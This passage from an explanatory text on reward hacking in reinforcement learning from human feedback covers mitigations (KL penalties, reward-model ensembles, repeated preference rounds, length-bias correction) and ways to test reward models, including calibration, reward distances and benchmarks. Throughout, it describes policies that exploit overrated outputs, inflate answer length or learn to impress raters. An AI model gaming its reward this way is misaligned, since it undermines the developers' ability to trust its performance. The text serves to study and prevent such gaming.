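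That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, and another always cleans the kitchen. They score 0.5 and 0 on the proxy, but 0.5 and 1 on the owner's true objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is possible, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives treats all policies as equally good. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy does not help. With a finite list of policies, however, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

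The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it allows a change for the worse, even if training never makes that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy produces a policy with a lower true score than the policy the developer started with.

A small error in the learned objective does not guarantee good behaviour, according to a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). The average error can be low while regret, the gap between a policy's true score and the best possible one, is high.

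A reward model can have a small average error on its training data and a large one on the answers a policy learns to write. Suppose one worthless answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the answers in the training data, and the reward model gives it 10 points. The model scores every other answer correctly, at zero, so its average error on the training data is only 0.001 points. If a policy always writes the overrated answer, the average error on its answers is 10 points, which is 10,000 times as large. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound with the same structure, in which the error on the training data is multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data. Developers can therefore try to reduce the error on the training data, the policy's distance from that data, or both.

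### Limiting the distance

A KL penalty limits the distance. If the original policy writes the overrated answer 1 time in 10,000, the result depends on β, the strength of the penalty:

| β | How often the best policy writes the overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

A strong enough penalty prevents the failure. But it would apply just as strongly to an equally rare answer that deserved its 10 points, because it depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether its score is right.

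In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the strength of the penalty did not change the true score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty worked like stopping early, though they warn that these results may depend on the training settings. Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for leaving the training data, using another neural network to estimate the distance. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy exploited that network's errors as well. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) cites a 2025 argument that KL penalties can be too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably.

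Stopping early is simpler. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats objectives as directions and gives a stopping point before which the true score is guaranteed not to fall, provided the developer knows the largest possible angle between the learned objective and the true one. To keep this guarantee, training has to stop as soon as the score would start to fall under even one possible true objective, even if it would still rise under most of them. Developers rarely know the angle, so they need rougher rules, such as the advice from MolSkill's developers to stop near the highest scores in the data.

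*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that limits on distance need to be combined with changes to the reward, because less optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and a better reward can still fail if the policy optimises it too aggressively.

### Distrusting high scores

One way to make a reward more conservative is to train several reward models on the same choices and compare their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 2, 2 and 8, and all give answer B a score of 3. Taking the average ranks A above B, 4 to 3, because of a single faulty model, while taking the lowest score ranks B above A, 3 to 2.

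Taking the lowest score from several models prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one of them doesn't overrate the answer. It can't help when all the models make the same mistake, which is a risk if they were trained on the same data. It can also reject good answers that only some of the models score highly.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that an ensemble of three reward models reduced the decline seen with one. A single network with three output layers, which needs less compute, did about equally well. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that averaging was no better than using the latest reward model alone when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked much better.

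Pessimism also helps when a system only chooses among answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, 2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and presents a more pessimistic selection rule whose performance does not degrade as n grows. With such a rule, a developer could generate more answers without finding the n at which the true score peaks.

### Collecting new comparisons

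New comparisons can correct errors like the one behind the endless Pong rallies. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

b · d · ln k

Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances can be summed.

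Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of preference collection, using a large reward model in place of human raters to compare new answers to 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. After one round, policies that moved too far from their starting point had negative true scores, but after four rounds, policies that moved the same distance still had positive scores. The improvement slowed after the third round, and nothing the researchers tried eliminated overoptimisation completely.

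Training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked best. Restarting the policy from the original supervised model each time also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised. The language models were small, with 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

In robot tests, Tien and colleagues added ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds and compared them with one another and with the old ones. The learned objective still predicted choices well, but the policy still performed badly. Although they describe this test as preliminary, it shows that repeated rounds of new comparisons don't always repair an objective.

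### Correcting a known bias

When developers know which feature a reward model overvalues, they can correct for it directly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards according to answer length during training. With this method, Qwen3-8B's average answer grew by only 7 tokens, while its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Correcting one fault in a learned objective can also introduce another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 80 to 84 percent, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth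 and colleagues think a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging adds words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway.

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have judged the correction a success.

They also re-examined a published method that adjusts scores after training to remove the effect of length. Across all the prompts in one benchmark, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another.

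## Testing a learned objective

The simplest tests of a learned objective need only comparisons that the program did not train on, while the most demanding need a trained system and people to use it. An objective that fails a simple test isn't worth testing further, but an objective can pass all the simple tests and still train a bad policy.

### Held-out comparisons

Researchers usually start by setting some comparisons aside before fitting, then counting how often the learned objective scores the chosen option higher. Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and the highest achievable accuracy is below 100 percent because raters disagree.

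Suppose two raters agree 73 percent of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors roughly did. If each independently gives the majority answer with the same probability p on every pair, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

and p is about 0.84. An objective that always predicted the majority view would match a single rater's answer only 84 percent of the time.

Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling on accuracy. In the extreme case, raters are unanimous on 46 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They still agree 73 percent of the time, but no objective based on the options alone could match more than 73 percent of their answers. Finding the ceiling for a particular dataset requires several people to judge the same pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites 63 percent agreement for Anthropic's comparisons, which puts the ceiling between 63 and 75 percent.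 An accuracy of 70 percent could be excellent on that dataset but poor on one where raters nearly always agree.

Accuracy above the ceiling is a warning sign that copies of the test pairs got into the training data, or that the objective has learned the habits of individual raters.

High accuracy on old outputs is also weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and data is unlimited, the guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues prove covers only the kinds of pairs that raters compared. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how large the gap in accuracy can be, using another reward model in place of human raters. A reward model trained on an existing dataset correctly ranked 76 percent of pairs of answers from that dataset, but only 59 percent of pairs from the language model it would be used to train.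 A reward model trained on that language model's own answers correctly ranked 63 percent of the dataset pairs and 66 percent of the language model's pairs.

Some of the test pairs should therefore come from the system that will be trained on the objective. If the objective is much less accurate on those pairs, that is a reason to collect more comparisons before training. These pairs still don't cover outputs that appear later in training, which is how a robot arm trained on an objective with 96.6 percent accuracy could learn to fold up and spin.

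### Calibration

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, whether the two options' scores are close or far apart. But a search for high scores tends to select options that score far above the alternatives, so the size of the gap matters too. Calibration measures how well that gap predicts how often raters prefer the higher-scoring option. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 predicts that they will choose it 73 percent of the time. To check calibration, the tester groups pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's prediction with how often raters chose the higher-scoring option.

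Suppose the objective is 90 percent confident about 600 pairs but gets only 75 percent of them right, and is 60 percent confident about another 400 and gets 60 percent right. The expected calibration error is the average mismatch, weighted by the number of pairs:

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points

The pattern to worry about is the one in this example, where the objective is most overconfident when the gap is large.

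*WildReward* (2026) reports an error below 3 percentage points for its reward model, but only after rescaling. The researchers used half of the test pairs to fit a formula that converts score gaps into probabilities, then measured the error on the other half. The low error shows that larger gaps go with more reliable predictions. The original scores could still be overconfident, and a training algorithm that uses them directly gets no benefit from the correction.

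Scores can also mean different things for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 answers to each of 10 prompts, and plotted each answer's score against its rank. The relationship varied by prompt, so the same score could go to one of the best answers to one prompt and a middling answer to another. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show how scores for different prompts should compare.

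Good calibration doesn't make an objective useful. If the order of the options is random, an objective that predicts 50 percent for every pair is perfectly calibrated. A well-calibrated objective also reproduces raters' mistakes at the rate they make them.

### Altered pairs

In ordinary test pairs, the better answer may also be longer or better formatted, so an objective can rank the pair correctly just by rewarding length or formatting. A tester can check for this by padding an answer without adding information, which shouldn't raise its score, or by making one fact false without changing the style, which should lower it.

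The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes the RM-Bench benchmark as a test of sensitivity to subtle changes in content and resistance to style. On its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of three reward models ranked correctly, as listed in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
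|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 71.0 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 72.1 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The top two have almost the same average, but the first does worse than guessing when style favours the wrong answer. Training against the first would probably produce elaborate answers whether or not they were correct.

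A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers together and writes which is better. The order of the answers can affect its verdict, so the test is to swap them and see whether the verdict changes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, had their models read every pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The share of such pairs is a measure of order bias.

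Altered pairs reveal only the biases that testers thought to test. Checks on length and formatting would not have caught the music reward model that favoured singing. An alteration can also change more than intended, so testers should confirm that a padded answer is no better than the original.

### The distance between two objectives

A policy that behaves well can have a bad objective. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a robot that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

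Some researchers compare objectives directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one set of rewards from another doesn't work, because two objectives can assign very different rewards and still have the same best policy. For example, the best policy stays the same if every reward is doubled. It also stays the same under potential shaping, which adds reward when a robot moves to a more promising situation and subtracts it when the robot moves back.

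Their distance, EPIC, first removes the shaping. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′, the adjusted reward is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for actions and situations drawn at random, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Any shaping bonus in the original reward cancels against the averages. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted objectives over a broad sample of steps:

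distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent objectives have a distance of 0 and exact opposites a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the true reward lost by optimising the learned objective is at most 16/(1 − γ) times the distance, multiplied by the size of the rewards and by a second factor. This factor grows when the best policies take steps that are rare in the sample. With γ at 0.99, 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600, so the guarantee is useful only for extremely small distances.

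*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection. EPIC's guarantee covers only the best policies for each objective, but real training often stops short of them. *STARC* shows that EPIC gives no guarantee in either direction when regret is defined for any pair of policies. DARD, a successor to EPIC, accounts for how the environment responds to actions but came with no guarantee.

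The STARC family of distances also ignores differences that disappear when rewards are averaged over chance outcomes. For example, it treats an action that gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability as equivalent to one that always gives 5. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one objective can't do much harm by the standard of the other, and a large distance guarantees that it could. However, STARC depends on how the environment works, so a result may not carry over to a new one. EPIC can include steps that are impossible today but may become possible later.

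All these distances require a reference objective, and outside of benchmarks nobody has the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned objectives with one another, because a result that many methods reach is more likely to be right. If objectives fitted to the same choices are far apart, those choices aren't enough to determine what people want. Even objectives that are close together may share a mistake that comes from the data.

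### Reward-model benchmarks

Most developers of language models begin testing a reward model on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of which were previously unused questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25 percent. The last column shows the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in the paper's 2025 tests.

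| Part | How the builders identified good answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | A program checked the answer | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | Written criteria and a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | Bad answers responded to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | Manual check | 81.2 |

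The ties part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers, such as red and green, similar scores.

The overall score is the plain average of the six, and it was 84.1 for this model. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 with a 27-billion-parameter judge and 82.9 with a larger one. An average can hide a drop in one part. *BiArbiter* (2026) describes a reward model whose training widened the gaps between its scores. That model scored 78.8 on ties, down from 87.2 for the model it started from.

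Most of these questions have checkable answers, so a high score is better evidence of spotting errors than of matching people's taste. The questions may also cover different subjects from those in the intended use. Newer benchmarks cover mixed text and images (*Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) and long research reports (*DeepResearch RewardBench*, 2026).

Public tests also become less useful over time. By 2024, the top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the systems trained with them, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). A reward model that does much better on a public benchmark than on a developer's own fresh comparisons may have been trained too heavily on similar questions.

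How well RewardBench 2 predicts a reward model's results depends on how the developer will use the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 raised the language model's average on nine tasks from 54 to about 60. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models had this problem. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model.

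Later studies also found that a reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of how much it improves a language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used each of 13 reward models to train four language models. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 for generative reward models on one benchmark, though their accuracies ranged only from 73 to 76 percent, which leaves little variation to correlate. Whether these models also gave sound reasons for their choices was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.95.

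### Why the more accurate reward model can be the worse teacher

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a policy actually writes. Suppose a policy writes answers A and B equally often and almost never writes C, and the true ranking is A, B, C.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
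|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Less accurate | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

The accurate model rewards A barely more than B. The other model is wrong about B and C, but training with it quickly leads the policy to write A. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles this minimum time.

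An experiment tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a reward model as the true objective. Compressing the true objective's scores without changing their order produced a reward model that was perfectly accurate but poor for training. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66 percent of the policy's answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of those imperfect models worked better than the true objective. With longer training, however, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

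After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with true improvement, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to break the link with accuracy. High variance does not guarantee true improvement. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true score, because it was inaccurate.

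The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy, so the best reward model for training one language model may be a poor one for another. A developer can check the variance before training by scoring a few hundred of the policy's own answers. If answers to the same prompt get nearly identical scores, training will be slow, however accurate the reward model is. Variance matters less when the reward model is used to pick the best of several answers, because only the order of the scores counts. This helps explain why benchmarks predict how well a reward model picks answers much better than they predict how well it trains a policy.

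Shang and colleagues add that some mistakes are harmless. If a reward model wrongly prefers one bad answer to another, but scores both below the policy's current average, training moves the policy away from both. Not counting these mistakes usually made accuracy a better predictor, though still a weak one.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal in creative writing. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the writing models trained with them were worse. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the writer trained with the other judge peaked at 961. The ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and a small check with another model was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge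 had also been trained by different methods. The fall from 803 to 501 is still a useful warning, because testing the judge on fixed pairs would not have revealed it.

### Testing what the system produces

In the remaining tests, people compare the optimised system's outputs with the old system's, without knowing which is which. These people should not have supplied any of the training comparisons. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 53 percent is weak evidence that the new system is better. It helps to test versions from several stages of training. If the learned score keeps rising while the win rate stalls or falls, the system is past its best point.

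When a system does badly, the developer can use the learned objective to score its output and a known good output. If the good output scores higher, the problem is in the search, not the objective.

Fresh raters can still share the old raters' blind spots, so the developer also needs to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as whether the program runs, whether the customer returns the product, or how far the leg moves. This measure must have played no part in training or in choosing between versions, since either use would make it another target. *EnGRICH* (2026) has a good design for comparing reward models with a separate measure. Its four training runs used the same prompts, starting model and settings but different reward models, and evaluators independent of those reward models judged the results. If people prefer a system that does no better on outcome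 measures, it may have learned to impress them. Outcome measures can be incomplete too. In the spinal-cord trial, for example, the leg sensors recorded movement but not comfort.

Some faults appear only after release. If one answer in 200 is seriously wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 random answers has a 61 percent chance of seeing no serious errors, while a million users will see thousands. Signs of such faults include a drift in the length or variety of outputs, more complaints or reversed decisions, and approval that rises while outcomes stay the same. The developer should also be ready to restore the previous version, as OpenAI had to do in April 2025.

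Monitoring should cover people's preferences as well as the system's behaviour. Repeating some of the original queries with the same people every few months would show whether their preferences have changed. If they have, the objective is out of date, even if it was right at release.
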